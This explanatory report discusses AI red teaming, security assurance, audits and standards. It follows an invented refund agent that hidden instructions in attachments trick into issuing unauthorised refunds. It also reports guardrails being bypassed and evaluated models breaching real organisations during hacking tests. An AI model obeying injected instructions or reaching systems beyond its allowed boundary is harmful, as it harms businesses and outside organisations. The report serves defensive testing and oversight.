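Suppose testers send the refund agent 1,000 attack messages from a published collection, and it resists 990 of them. An attacker with the same collection will find the ten that work and keep sending only those, so the 99% resistance rate does not mean the agent is 99% secure.

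An attacker without the collection also has a good chance of succeeding. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that n attempts all fail is 0.99^n, so the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Messages to a chat service cost almost nothing, and one success may be enough because the attacker can repeat it on other orders.

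The 99% also depends on which messages the testers include. If they add 1,000 that the agent easily resists, the figure rises to 99.5%, although the agent is no safer. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) notes that the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get through, can differ between sessions, so an auditor may be unable to reproduce it. The review suggests running the tests repeatedly to get a rough benchmark. It also warns against comparing different applications on this figure alone. For example, messages unrelated to banking are a poor test of a bank's chatbot.

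Repeating the tests makes the figure steadier, but it still isn't the probability that the shop is safe. To calculate that, the shop would need to know which attacks people will try, and attackers can choose their attacks after seeing the defences.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defences, that new defences often appear very powerful against a fixed list of attacks but do badly when somebody tries a type of attack that their designers did not foresee. They think the people who propose a defence should also try to break it, but this is difficult and slow, so many evaluations are less rigorous than they should be.

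Srivastava and colleagues describe two studies of guardrails, which are filters that check a model's inputs or outputs. In one, the filters' performance varied greatly with the style of attack, and simple filters sometimes did as well as the most advanced ones against unfamiliar attacks. In the other, researchers got past widely used filters in up to 100% of attempts.

Security assurance also has theoretical limits. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. The result does not establish how long an attacker would need to find the prompt, but testing can provide some evidence.

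### What a security claim can rest on

A security claim is easier to judge if it states the attacker's access, skill and effort. To use invented figures, the shop might claim that a specialist made 2,000 attempts over five days without obtaining an unauthorised refund. It would add that the specialist had read the agent's instructions and could send messages and attach files. A reader can then consider whether a real fraudster would try harder. A £60 refund would not justify five days of skilled work, but a method that worked on 500 orders would bring in £30,000.

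Vassilev and colleagues defend testing before release on similar grounds. It can close many routes into a system, making an attack too difficult for most would-be attackers or more effort than they are willing to make. But they think organisations may need other measures. Since no current defence fully protects a model from instructions hidden in the material it reads, designers can assume that some attacks will succeed. Designers might split the work between models with different permissions, or let a model reach untrusted material only through a narrow interface.

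The shop could therefore argue that the agent is hard to manipulate, that the refund tool limits the loss if someone succeeds, that staff would notice within a day, and that they could switch the tool off in minutes. Attack tests support only the first claim. For the others, the shop needs to check the tool's code, test the alarm and rehearse the shutdown. This takes more work than quoting a success rate, but a new attack wouldn't invalidate the whole argument.

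### Planning the attacks

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) divides most of the work between developers, who create or adapt an AI system, and system operators, who put it into use. The shop is both, because it adapts a model it bought and runs the result. The code is voluntary. It uses "shall" for what an organisation must do to comply and "should" for recommendations.

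Developers and operators are required to analyse the threats to their systems, and to repeat the analysis whenever someone adds or changes a setting at any stage. Developers are also required to manage the risks of functions that a system does not need. For example, the shop could ask whether its agent needs to read attached receipts, since most orders are already in the database. If only people returning gifts need this function, the shop might remove it and pass those customers to staff, which would eliminate a whole type of attack.

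To choose attack types, the testers can start from what an attacker might want. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four kinds of harm, which might take these forms at the shop:

- **Integrity:** the agent pays a refund outside the rules.
- **Availability:** the agent becomes too slow or confused to serve real customers.
- **Privacy:** the agent reveals another customer's address.
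- **Misuse:** somebody gets the agent to produce harmful material that has nothing to do with refunds.

They treat attacks through suppliers separately, such as tampering with a model before the buyer receives it. A tester who thought only about refunds would probably forget privacy, and a privacy failure could cost the shop more. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) notes that real attacks are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers, so it makes sense to begin with simple, low-effort attempts.

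Majumdar and colleagues also criticise companies for red teaming only systems they have already built. They want red teaming to begin when somebody first proposes a system and continue until the organisation retires it. In the first exercise, which needs no software, people from different departments ask whether the problem needs AI, how an adversary might exploit the system, and what the system must never do.

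The shop might hold such a discussion before developers connect the agent to the refund tool. It could then test the first working version, the version it intends to launch, and every major change after that. Scheduling these steps in the project plan would help avoid the late start that most of the red teamers interviewed in China described.

### One finding from discovery to closure

In this invented example, the risk manager asks the testers to try an old order, a long conversation and hidden instructions together, which is one of the combinations missing from the refund agent's test record. The security team is made up of the test lead, two testers and an outside specialist. The product manager and the developers are the model team, and the chief operating officer owns the risk.

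| Step | Security team | Model team | Risk owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Records the version, the steps and the result | Reproduces the fault | Hears about it the same day |
| Severity | Proposes a rating | Can dispute the facts | Decides if the teams disagree |
| Repair | Explains how the attack works | Chooses and builds the repair | Accepts the cost and the delay |
| Retest | Attacks the repaired system | Answers questions about the repair | Sees all results, including failures |
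| Closure | Adds the test to the standard plan | Updates the documentation | Accepts the residual risk in writing |

On 9 November the testers run the combination 100 times in their copy of the order database. The agent issues an unauthorised refund in 34 runs, and the test lead stops the release. The testers keep the exact messages in a restricted folder because someone could use them to attack the agent.

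The security team rates the finding as high severity, so under the shop's rules the agent cannot launch until the developers have repaired the fault. A stranger needs only the chat window to exploit it, and no expertise once somebody has shared the method. One person holding 50 conversations a day could expect about 17 refunds, worth £1,020. The agent's replies look normal, so customers would not complain. The product manager objects that the agent issued no unauthorised refunds in the 1,200 earlier runs, which is true, but an attacker has no reason to keep to the 12 combinations in those tests.

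In the first repair, the developers change the agent's instructions so that long conversations include a reminder to ignore commands in attachments. The testers send the original messages another 100 times, and the agent issues no unauthorised refunds. If the shop tested only against a fixed list, it would close the finding at this point. But the outside specialist, who knows exactly what the developers changed, spends two days on new variations and gets refunds in 6 of 400 attempts. At that rate, an attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding within about 200 attempts.

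For the second repair, the developers put the 30-day rule into the refund tool. A few lines of ordinary code block refunds on orders that are too old, whatever the agent requests. The specialist makes another 400 attempts. The agent requests an improper refund in five of them, and the tool blocks all five. The testers also check orders close to the deadline and find that the tool wrongly refuses some refunds on day 30, because the developers counted from dispatch instead of delivery. After the developers correct this, 300 legitimate refunds go through.

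The security team closes the finding on 20 November. Hidden instructions can still influence what the agent writes, so it might give a customer false information. The chief operating officer accepts this risk in writing until 26 February, provided that staff receive an alert if the tool refuses more than three requests in a day and that developers don't give the agent any new tools without another threat analysis.

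The testers will rerun the new test whenever the supplier changes the model. They also need to rerun it if the shop moves to a compressed copy to save money. Vassilev and colleagues explain that compressed copies inherit the original's weaknesses and can add others, and they advise organisations to monitor these copies continuously.

**Disclosure.** The shop cannot stop the model it bought from tending to lose track of its instructions, so it reports the problem privately to the supplier. The UK government's code requires developers to tell operators about security threats they cannot resolve, and requires operators to tell users. The government recommends that these notices describe the risk, its possible effects and what people can do about it. The shop can give its customers that information without publishing the messages that triggered the problem. The code also requires developers and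 operators to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, so that outsiders who find a weakness know where to report it.

**Incident response.** If a customer had discovered the fault after launch, the shop would have needed to act within hours. It could have switched off the refund tool, left the agent answering questions, and searched the logs for refunds on old orders. The code requires developers and operators to create, test and maintain incident management and recovery plans. Operators should also be able to restore a known working version. A rehearsal can reveal simple problems, such as only one developer knowing how to switch off the tool.

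### The main guidance and its current status

NIST's taxonomy gives organisations common names for attacks and describes the limits of each defence. It does not set how much risk an organisation should tolerate, because that depends on how the AI system is used. Vassilev and colleagues completed the current final edition in March 2025, with contributors from Cisco and from the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security. The draft that NIST published for comment in November 2026 has not replaced it.

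The UK government published its code on 31 January 2025 and planned from the start to turn it into an international standard. It submitted the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of Europe's official standards bodies. In April, ETSI (2025) issued a technical specification with 13 principles, which it expanded into 72 more detailed ones. In December, it adopted a full European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard also builds on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

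National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. Estonia's version has been valid since 31 December 2025, according to EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Serbia's standards body published its own on 31 March 2026, according to ISS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). These dates are no evidence that companies follow the standard. National adoption also doesn't make it law, and the Estonian catalogue lists no directive or regulation connected with it.

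Support for the code before publication is similarly weak evidence of what organisations do. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) reports that it received 123 responses to its request for views and that 80% of respondents supported its plan for a code and a standard. People who answer such a request are likely to be unusually interested in the subject, and responding did not oblige them to do anything.

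The *AI Testing Guide* (OWASP, 2025) offers more detailed help with the tests themselves. OWASP, a volunteer organisation best known for its advice on website security, published version 1 on 26 November 2025. Threat modelling comes before the tests, which fall into four groups: the application, the model, the infrastructure and the data. OWASP calls the guide a standard, but the guide lacks the official status of ETSI's document. OWASP has also released version 1.0 of a separate verification standard for AI, which it says supplies testable technical controls for the more general advice in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

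The table compares the provisions of these four documents. The UK code and the ETSI standard share a row because their wording on these subjects is almost identical.

| Guidance | Responsibility | Evidence | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Leaves it to each organisation | Tests in which people try to break a defence with new attacks | Continuous monitoring of compressed models |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Developers and operators both have to test; independent testers are recommended | A record of the system's design and operation; developers should share test findings with operators | Required for released models that an organisation intends to use; recommended after major updates |
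| OWASP guide | Addresses developers, auditors and risk officers, among others | Results of repeatable tests in four areas | The same tests can be run again after a change |

The UK code and the ETSI standard are the most useful of these for deciding who does what, but an organisation can meet every requirement marked "shall" with a fairly weak programme. Its own developers could run all the security tests, set no pass mark and keep the findings from the operators. A buyer who wants more should ask whether the organisation also follows the recommendations on independent testers, shared findings and new tests after updates.

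The UK government's code requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems can withstand attacks. Nobody could demonstrate this if the requirement is read literally, given the theoretical limits that Vassilev and colleagues describe. The government also warns in the code that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after an organisation has applied controls. A sensible reading is that a system should withstand the attacks in its threat model to an agreed degree.

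An organisation could take its duties from the ETSI standard, the attack types from NIST's taxonomy and the tests from OWASP's guide. The ETSI standard still cites the 2023 edition of the taxonomy, so testers should look up the 2025 edition instead. *General controls*, from a different OWASP project called the AI Exchange, advises firms to assign separate responsibility for models, data and risk governance. The shop's division of roles already covers the models and the risk, but nobody is yet responsible for the customer messages that the testers reuse.

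### Does red teaming give assurance?

People who recommend red teaming disagree about what a good result means. OWASP presents its guide as a way to verify that AI "behaves safely as intended", which suggests that a system can pass. Srivastava and colleagues, at the technology company Infosys, write that red teaming validates existing defences and that automating it makes it faster, cheaper and more consistent. Automation lets testers try more messages, but if the messages all come from the same few ideas, the test may be no better than a fixed list.

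Majumdar and colleagues are more sceptical about current practice, arguing that red teams concentrate on faults in models and neglect the surrounding systems, users and organisations. The field also lacks agreement on what a red-teaming exercise should cover and how to judge it. An organisation needs to record the problems that testers find, rank them by risk, repair them and check that the repairs cause no new problems. Without these steps, they say, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise". The study of red teams in China lends this worry some support, since managers there sometimes preferred publicity to unwelcome findings.

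The disagreement is partly about what "red teaming" means. Red teaming that ends with a list of faults offers little assurance, because a longer list might mean either a worse system or better testers. It can support a limited claim if it also includes repair and further attacks, as in the shop's example. Majumdar and colleagues would widen red teaming much further, to include legal staff, managers and ethicists, who might well notice risks that engineers miss. But an exercise that covers everything could leave less time for skilled attacks, which the organisation would still need somebody to carry out.

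A successful attack is strong evidence of a weakness, but a failed one is much weaker evidence of security. How much a failed attack shows depends on who tried, for how long and with what access. Three weeks of failed attempts by a specialist who can read the model's parameters should reassure an organisation more than an afternoon of failed attempts by two interns. A red-team report that omits these details is almost useless as assurance, even if the testers did excellent work.

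Comparing the faults that two teams find separately can give a rough idea of how many remain undiscovered. Suppose team A finds 12 faults and team B finds 10, including 6 that team A also found. Team B has found half of the faults that team A found. If it has also found half of all the faults, there are 20 in total. The two teams have found 16 different faults between them, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

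This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to miss faults that are hard to find. An attacker may need only one of the four. The method is still useful for deciding whether to pay for more testing. If the two lists barely overlap, many faults probably remain, and the organisation should hesitate to release the system.

### Keeping the tests contained

To find out whether a model can break into computers, a developer has to let it try, and should do so on practice targets that belong to nobody else. In 2026 several companies found that the separation between their tests and other people's systems had failed.

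Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Meta and Google also disclosed in 2026 that models under evaluation had reached real organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so four leading developers have now had such incidents, which suggests that the problem goes beyond one careless team.

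The Anthropic evaluations were misconfigured, so the failure was partly in how people had organised the tests. Either nobody checked the boundary before the models started work, or the check missed the mistake. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A pause gives staff time to find similar mistakes, but it offers no protection after testing resumes unless the organisation also changes how it prepares the tests.

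Existing guidance deals with this only indirectly. The UK government's code requires developers to keep separate environments for developing and tuning models, backed by technical controls and only the permissions the work needs. An organisation should apply the same rule to its tests, where a model may have dangerous abilities and instructions to use them.

Containment is a claim about a system, so somebody can test it. Before the model receives any tools, a tester can try to reach an outside address from the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails. The check needs repeating whenever somebody changes the environment, because one altered setting can open a connection. Other precautions are mostly a matter of organisation:

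- One named person approves the boundary in writing and can stop the test.
- The plan lists every system that the model may touch, and technical controls block the rest.
- Practice targets use internet names reserved for examples, so that a stray request reaches nobody.
- Somebody watches outgoing traffic during the test, including at night if the test runs overnight.
- A contract with an outside evaluator states who is responsible for the boundary and who has to report a breach.

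These precautions make tests slower and somewhat less realistic. An agent may behave differently on the open internet than in a closed copy of a few websites, so a contained test can miss faults. Testers can reduce this problem by building better copies, but they should not connect a model instructed to hack to systems whose owners have not agreed to the test.

The shop's tests are much less dangerous, but its agent can send emails and move money. A trial agent working on copied orders could still do damage by emailing real customers about refunds they had never requested. The test lead therefore replaces customers' addresses with invented ones and disconnects the payment service before each series of runs.

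If a test reaches somebody else's system, the organisation running it should treat this as a security incident, even if it sees no harm. The test lead should stop every run that uses the same environment and preserve the logs. A manager outside the product team should then contact the affected organisation the same day, because its staff may otherwise spend weeks looking for a criminal.

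## Outside audits, certificates and bought-in models

So far, the people judging the refund agent and the vans' sign reader have mostly worked for the firms that use them. Customers, insurers and regulators may want an outsider's opinion. The value of that opinion depends largely on what the outsider could see.

### What an auditor can learn from each kind of access

An auditor who can only query a system can still find serious faults. The refund agent's worst fault occurred in 34% of runs, so an auditor who tried the right combination three times would have had a 71% chance of seeing it. But the auditor would first have to think of that combination. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that query-only methods are unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, including adversarial examples. An auditor limited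 to queries also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it.

Access to the model's internals makes the search much faster. To attack an image classifier, an auditor needs to know how a small change to each of a photograph's 150,528 numbers would affect the answer. An auditor with the internals can calculate all of these effects at once. With queries alone, the simplest method is to change one number at a time, which takes 150,529 queries, or about 42 hours at one per second. This method also works only if the classifier reports a score, because changing one number will rarely change the label. Cleverer methods need far fewer queries, but Casper and colleagues find that attacks using the internals are still more effective.

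Partial access to the internals, known as grey-box access, can also help. Suppose the refund agent has a 0.2% chance of approving a particular request that it should refuse. An auditor who sends the request 1,000 times has a 14% chance of never seeing the mistake. If the decision depends on a single word, and the supplier reveals the probabilities of the model's possible next words, the auditor can see the risk directly.

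Auditors can use documents and interviews to answer different questions, such as whether the reviewer could really have stopped the release. The table shows how each kind of access applies to the vans' sign reader.

| Access | A conclusion it could support | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Version 2 misread 2% of these fog photographs | Failures on pictures that nobody tried; whether developers had trained on the test photographs |
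| Model internals | The strongest known attacks caused no misreading within a stated change to the picture | Faults in the camera and other software; how the developers chose their own tests |
| Documents and staff | The firm set its threshold before testing, and the reviewer had the power to object | Whether the model behaves as the records suggest |

Documents alone give an auditor weak evidence, because they may describe an older version of the system or a plan that nobody carried out. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit should include at least query access, which provides evidence about the actual system and shows how the whole of it behaves. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that queries are not enough for a rigorous audit.

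The time outside evaluators are given also limits what they can conclude. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most outside evaluations of a model. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat tests that went wrong, so they tend to find only obvious problems. These evaluations looked for dangerous abilities rather than a loss of robustness, but in either case, finding nothing in a short search is weak evidence that there is no problem.

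*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much access the auditor has and how long the audit takes. An audit at the lowest level lasts a few weeks and relies on queries and limited private information. The next level takes months and adds grey-box access, internal safety cases and interviews with staff in several departments. Few ordinary business systems would justify months of auditing, but any auditor can likewise state the level of access alongside the conclusion.

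Developers reasonably object that auditors with deeper access might leak trade secrets or details that help attackers. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises, or through an interface that lets them analyse a model without copying it. Charnock and colleagues think such measures can probably contain the risks, but acknowledge that some of the tools are not yet efficient enough for large models. If a developer refuses deeper access, its product may still be sound, but the auditor should draw more limited conclusions about it.

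### Certificates, tests and audited claims

A supplier may describe its product as "independently assured" when an outsider has examined only the supplier's management. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), by the CDEI, a UK government advisory body, borrows five elements of assurance from accounting that help to show what such a claim covers. They are a relationship between three parties (someone responsible for the subject, an independent practitioner and a user of the result), their agreement on what the practitioner will examine, evidence, suitable criteria to compare it with, and the practitioner's conclusion. A buyer should find out what the practitioner examined before reading the conclusion.

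An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management system, meaning its policies, roles and procedures for AI. Senior managers have to assign responsibilities and authority. An annex lists controls for defining roles, letting staff report concerns, documenting how the organisation checks its AI systems, and dividing responsibilities with suppliers and customers. The organisation can leave out a control if it justifies the omission. It sets its own test criteria, because the standard contains no pass marks for robustness.

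Suppose the company that supplies the vans' sign reader has this certificate. Under its written procedure, each release must read at least 99.5% of 5,000 photographs correctly, a reviewer outside the development team must check the result, and the head of engineering must sign it. Version 2 reads 4,995 correctly, the reviewer finds no mistake, and the head of engineering signs. A certification auditor later examines the records of three releases, interviews the reviewer and confirms that staff followed the procedure each time.

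All 5,000 photographs show signs in clear weather. In glare, version 2 misreads one sign in ten. The supplier has followed its procedure and the certificate is accurate, but the model is fragile. A good certification auditor might ask why the supplier never tests in bad weather, and could record this as a weakness in the supplier's risk assessment, but it isn't the auditor's job to collect new photographs for testing the model.

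| Kind of assurance | What the outsider examined | What the delivery firm learns |
|---|---|---|
| Certified management system | Policies, roles and a sample of records | The supplier organises its AI work in a recognised way |
| Tested product | Version 2 on 1,000 fog photographs | Version 2 misread 2% of those photographs |
| Audited claim | The evidence that version 2 misreads fewer than 0.5% of signs in these vans | An outsider with stated access found the evidence sufficient, or did not |

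The certificate still has some value, because a supplier with defined roles and version records can more easily answer a buyer's questions and repair faults. The buyer should ask which products and departments the certificate covers, and which controls the supplier left out.

The buyer should also ask who issued the certificate. Certifiers vary, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those that audit AI management systems. UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, checks certifiers and has been developing accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate from an unaccredited body may be good, but the buyer has less reason to assume so.

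### The EU AI Act and its standards

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, such as those that sort job applications or form part of certain medical devices. The refund agent would probably not count, because customer service is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether these arise inside the system or in its surroundings, and must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers need measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The Act sets no failure rate for an "appropriate" level, so providers have to choose and defend a threshold.

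Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system that sets out in writing how and how often they test before, during and after development, and what managers and other staff are responsible for. Small providers can do this in proportion to their size. Article 11 and Annex IV also require providers to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on the market. It covers the test data, the measures of robustness, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The shop's one-page record contains much of the same information, though the provider of a high-risk system would need far more detail.

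For most uses on the list, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. An outside body takes part in the assessment for some biometric systems and many regulated products. A recruitment system can therefore reach the market legally without any outsider having tested its robustness, though the documentation allows an authority to check it later.

The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed providers' high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Guidance that gives August 2026 as the start date, such as a 2024 briefing by the JRC (the European Commission's research service), is out of date.

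European standards are meant to specify how a provider can meet these general duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness and cybersecurity separately among the subjects on which the Commission has requested standards. If the EU cites a finished standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the duties it covers (a "presumption of conformity").

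The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the furthest along. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government summary from July, lists it as published. Publication alone does not create the presumption of conformity. The EU must also cite the standard, and it is unclear whether it has done so yet. Since the committee wrote EN 18286 for the Act, a provider should not assume that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will be an adequate substitute.

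The cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282* from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is still a draft. It went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027, less than eleven months before the first high-risk duties apply. The draft covers adversarial testing, assumptions about what an attacker knows, events that call for new tests, and acceptance criteria. Providers may use alternative measures if a technique is not reasonably attainable, as long as they justify this in their documentation. The drafters state that the measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

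No dedicated European standard for robustness has been published, and the draft is hard to trace. Serbia's standards body, ISS, listed part 2 of the draft prEN 18229 as covering accuracy and robustness, with comments closing in January 2026. But in Luxembourg's July list, part 2 covers transparency, and no title mentions robustness. The committee may have moved the material to another part or another document. Until this is clear, a provider could use methods from the international ISO/IEC 24029 series, but would have to make its own case that those methods satisfy Article 15.

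The standards organisations have tried to speed up publication. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they can publish a draft without the usual formal vote if national members respond positively to it, and leave the comments for the next version. Firms get a standard to work from sooner, but the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

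### American audit rules for frontier developers

Several American measures concern audits of frontier developers, the few companies that build the most advanced models. These measures have limited relevance to robustness in ordinary products. A firm should check each bill's current text and status before relying on it.

- **Illinois SB 315** is aimed at frontier developers. If an audit checks only whether a developer follows its own safety plan, it reaches robustness only as far as the plan does. Such plans mostly concern catastrophic harm, though they often include tests of whether safeguards hold against people trying to get round them.
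- **California SB 813**, as its sponsor introduced it in 2025, would let private bodies with state approval certify developers' safety, in return for some protection in lawsuits. Robustness would matter if such a body made it a condition.
- **California AB 1405** would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. It concerns the auditors and sets no test for models.
- **The White House accord** of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). None of these is a robustness test, and the accord is not legally enforceable.

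Even after a thorough audit of the company behind the refund agent's model, the shop would still have to test everything it has added to that model.

### Using another firm's model

Most organisations buy AI instead of building it, which makes purchasing an important point of control, as techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* points out. The buyer usually knows the least about the model but deals directly with the customers affected when it fails. American bank supervisors say a bank should validate a supplier's model even if the supplier withholds the code or data.

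Organisations that buy in AI models can start by asking suppliers for evidence. The UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool (accessible)*, a self-assessment for organisations, includes questions on whether they always, sometimes or never obtain documentation from suppliers, and whether they have set conditions for no longer using a system. None of its questions is specifically about robustness testing, so a firm could give good answers throughout without having run a robustness test.

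The buyer should ask the supplier for specific details rather than general documentation: the exact version tested, the test conditions, the number of trials, the failures under each condition and any known weaknesses.

Results for each condition matter because the supplier's customers may work in different surroundings. Suppose the supplier of the sign reader tells the delivery firm that its failure rate in use is 0.18%, which is correct for a sunny region with 98% clear weather, 1.5% fog and 0.5% glare. In the delivery firm's own weather, the sign reader fails on 0.45% of signs, two and a half times as often. The firm can calculate this from the three separate failure rates, but not from the 0.18% alone.

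**Testing in context.** A supplier's evidence cannot replace the buyer's own tests, because the buyer adds instructions, data and users that the supplier never saw. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* describes several such tests. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose partners include technology companies, and Resaro sells AI testing.

A German state's interior ministry wanted a chatbot to answer citizens' questions about crime statistics, a few weeks before an election. Resaro assessed it on twelve measures of quality. The tests included repeated questions, odd spellings, questions outside its subject, and attempts to override its instructions over several messages. Ministry staff could look at individual prompts to judge whether a failure mattered. The minister used the results to decide whether to launch it, and Resaro reports that the chatbot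 has since performed as expected.

In another case, Resaro tested a legal research tool that finds court decisions and legislation and then writes an answer. The answers were faithful to the sources the tool had found, but the tool often missed the most relevant ones, so a lawyer could receive an accurate summary of the wrong cases. Testing the language model alone would probably not have revealed this, because the fault was in the search. Resaro chose these cases to promote its own method, so they show what testing in context can find but not how often it finds such faults.

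A bought-in model can change without the buyer doing anything. The contract should let the buyer stay on a fixed version for a stated period, require notice of changes, and allow time to test the replacement. If the supplier refuses, the buyer could run the same 50 requests every night. This would catch a severe change quickly, though a small decline might take weeks to show.

Comparing overall scores can miss new failures when a model is updated. In the shop's test record, 1,158 of 1,200 replies (96.5%) were acceptable. A new version could get the same score even if 25 replies that were acceptable before are now wrong and 25 that were wrong are now acceptable. If most of the new failures concern gifts, the update has harmed one group of customers. Some replies vary by chance, so the testers should repeat the 25 requests that newly failed before concluding that the update caused the failures.

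A supplier may decline to share test results or to let the buyer attack the model, and the buyer then has to claim less. Instead of telling customers that the agent is secure against manipulation, the shop could say that its testers attacked agent 1.5 through the chat window between 3 and 20 November 2026 and obtained no refund outside the rules after the final repair. It would add that it has no evidence on tampering during the supplier's training.

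It can also limit the damage from an unknown weakness, as it did by putting the 30-day rule into the refund tool. If a system could cause serious harm and no such limit is available, the buyer should look for another supplier. Buyers of components for high-risk systems in the EU have more leverage, because the AI Act generally requires a written agreement on the information and technical access the supplier will provide.

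### The market for outside review

The main argument for outside review is that buyers cannot easily check a seller's claims, and sellers have a reason to present their best results. Partnership on AI and Resaro contrast this with buying a car. Independent crash tests let people compare cars without being engineers, but AI buyers have nothing equivalent.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, with an estimated 12,500 employees and £1.01 billion of economic output in 2024. Firms that provide third-party assurance are a relatively small part of that market. The market also covers fairness, privacy and governance, so its size is a poor guide to how much robustness testing anyone buys.

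Forecasts of the UK AI assurance market's gross value added, a measure of economic output, differ widely. The UK government thinks it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, while Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* estimates £6.53 billion if recent growth continues and many of the market's own barriers remain.

The UK government calls the quality of what these companies sell "currently unclear" and notes that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certifications in AI assurance skills. It also cites a World Privacy Forum finding that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. That finding concerns tools rather than auditors, but an audit may well include output from such a tool.

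Skilled auditors are also scarce. An auditor may need to understand machine learning, law, standards and the customer's industry, and assurance firms told the government that they struggle to find such people. In response, the government aims to build a profession, starting with a code of ethics and a skills framework. It judged that accrediting firms or certifying their methods would be premature while the standards are still developing. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends similar steps, along with public registers of auditors, complaints procedures and the power to remove members. These measures would make bad auditors easier to identify, but they will take years, and firms need to choose auditors in the meantime.

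Auditors find it hard to stay independent when the firm under review pays them, because they have a reason to be lenient if they want another contract. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points to Enron, the American energy company whose collapse showed what can happen when auditors depend on a client. It proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund for assessments, so that no assessor relies on one company. This might suit a few rich developers, but it would be cumbersome for thousands of small firms.

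A firm like the shop could take simpler precautions. The risk manager, rather than the product manager, could hire the auditor and agree a fixed fee before there are any results. The auditor could report directly to the chief operating officer. Several retailers that use the same supplier could share the cost of one review and each receive the full report, which would make the auditor less dependent on any one of them.

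Demand for outside review is low. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* attributes this partly to limited awareness of the risks, and predicts that regulation, legal liability and market expectations will increase demand. Insurers might eventually require reviews, but insurance mainly covers legal liability, and insurers need better assurance evidence before they can price the risk. Some people who want this market to grow also sell its services. Low demand might be a market failure, or some customers might have sensibly decided that reviews of uncertain quality aren't worth the price.

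Certification can be especially expensive for a small firm. The UK government cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The survey found that certification took an average of six months to a year, and that many firms did not seek it because of the cost. An AI supplier that updates its model every month would have released several newer versions by the time one was certified.

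A short, specific review is often better value. Suppose an outside specialist charges the shop £900 a day for five days, or £4,500. Wrongful refunds of £2,400 a year would not justify that. But if there is a 20% chance that the specialist finds a fault that would otherwise cost £30,000, the review saves £6,000 on average, more than its fee. The 20% is a guess, and it should be lower if the specialist gets only a demonstration and a folder of policies. For the same fee, the shop should give the specialist the test record, a working copy of the agent and permission to talk to the testers.

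## What organisations say they do

Since at least 2020, researchers, regulators and companies have asked organisations whether they follow this advice, but they have put different questions to different people. Some asked whether an organisation had the tools to resist attacks, and others asked how many of its systems it tested. The newest study asked people whether they thought certain practices were a good idea, so it doesn't measure how many organisations have adopted them.

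### Interviews at 28 organisations in 2020

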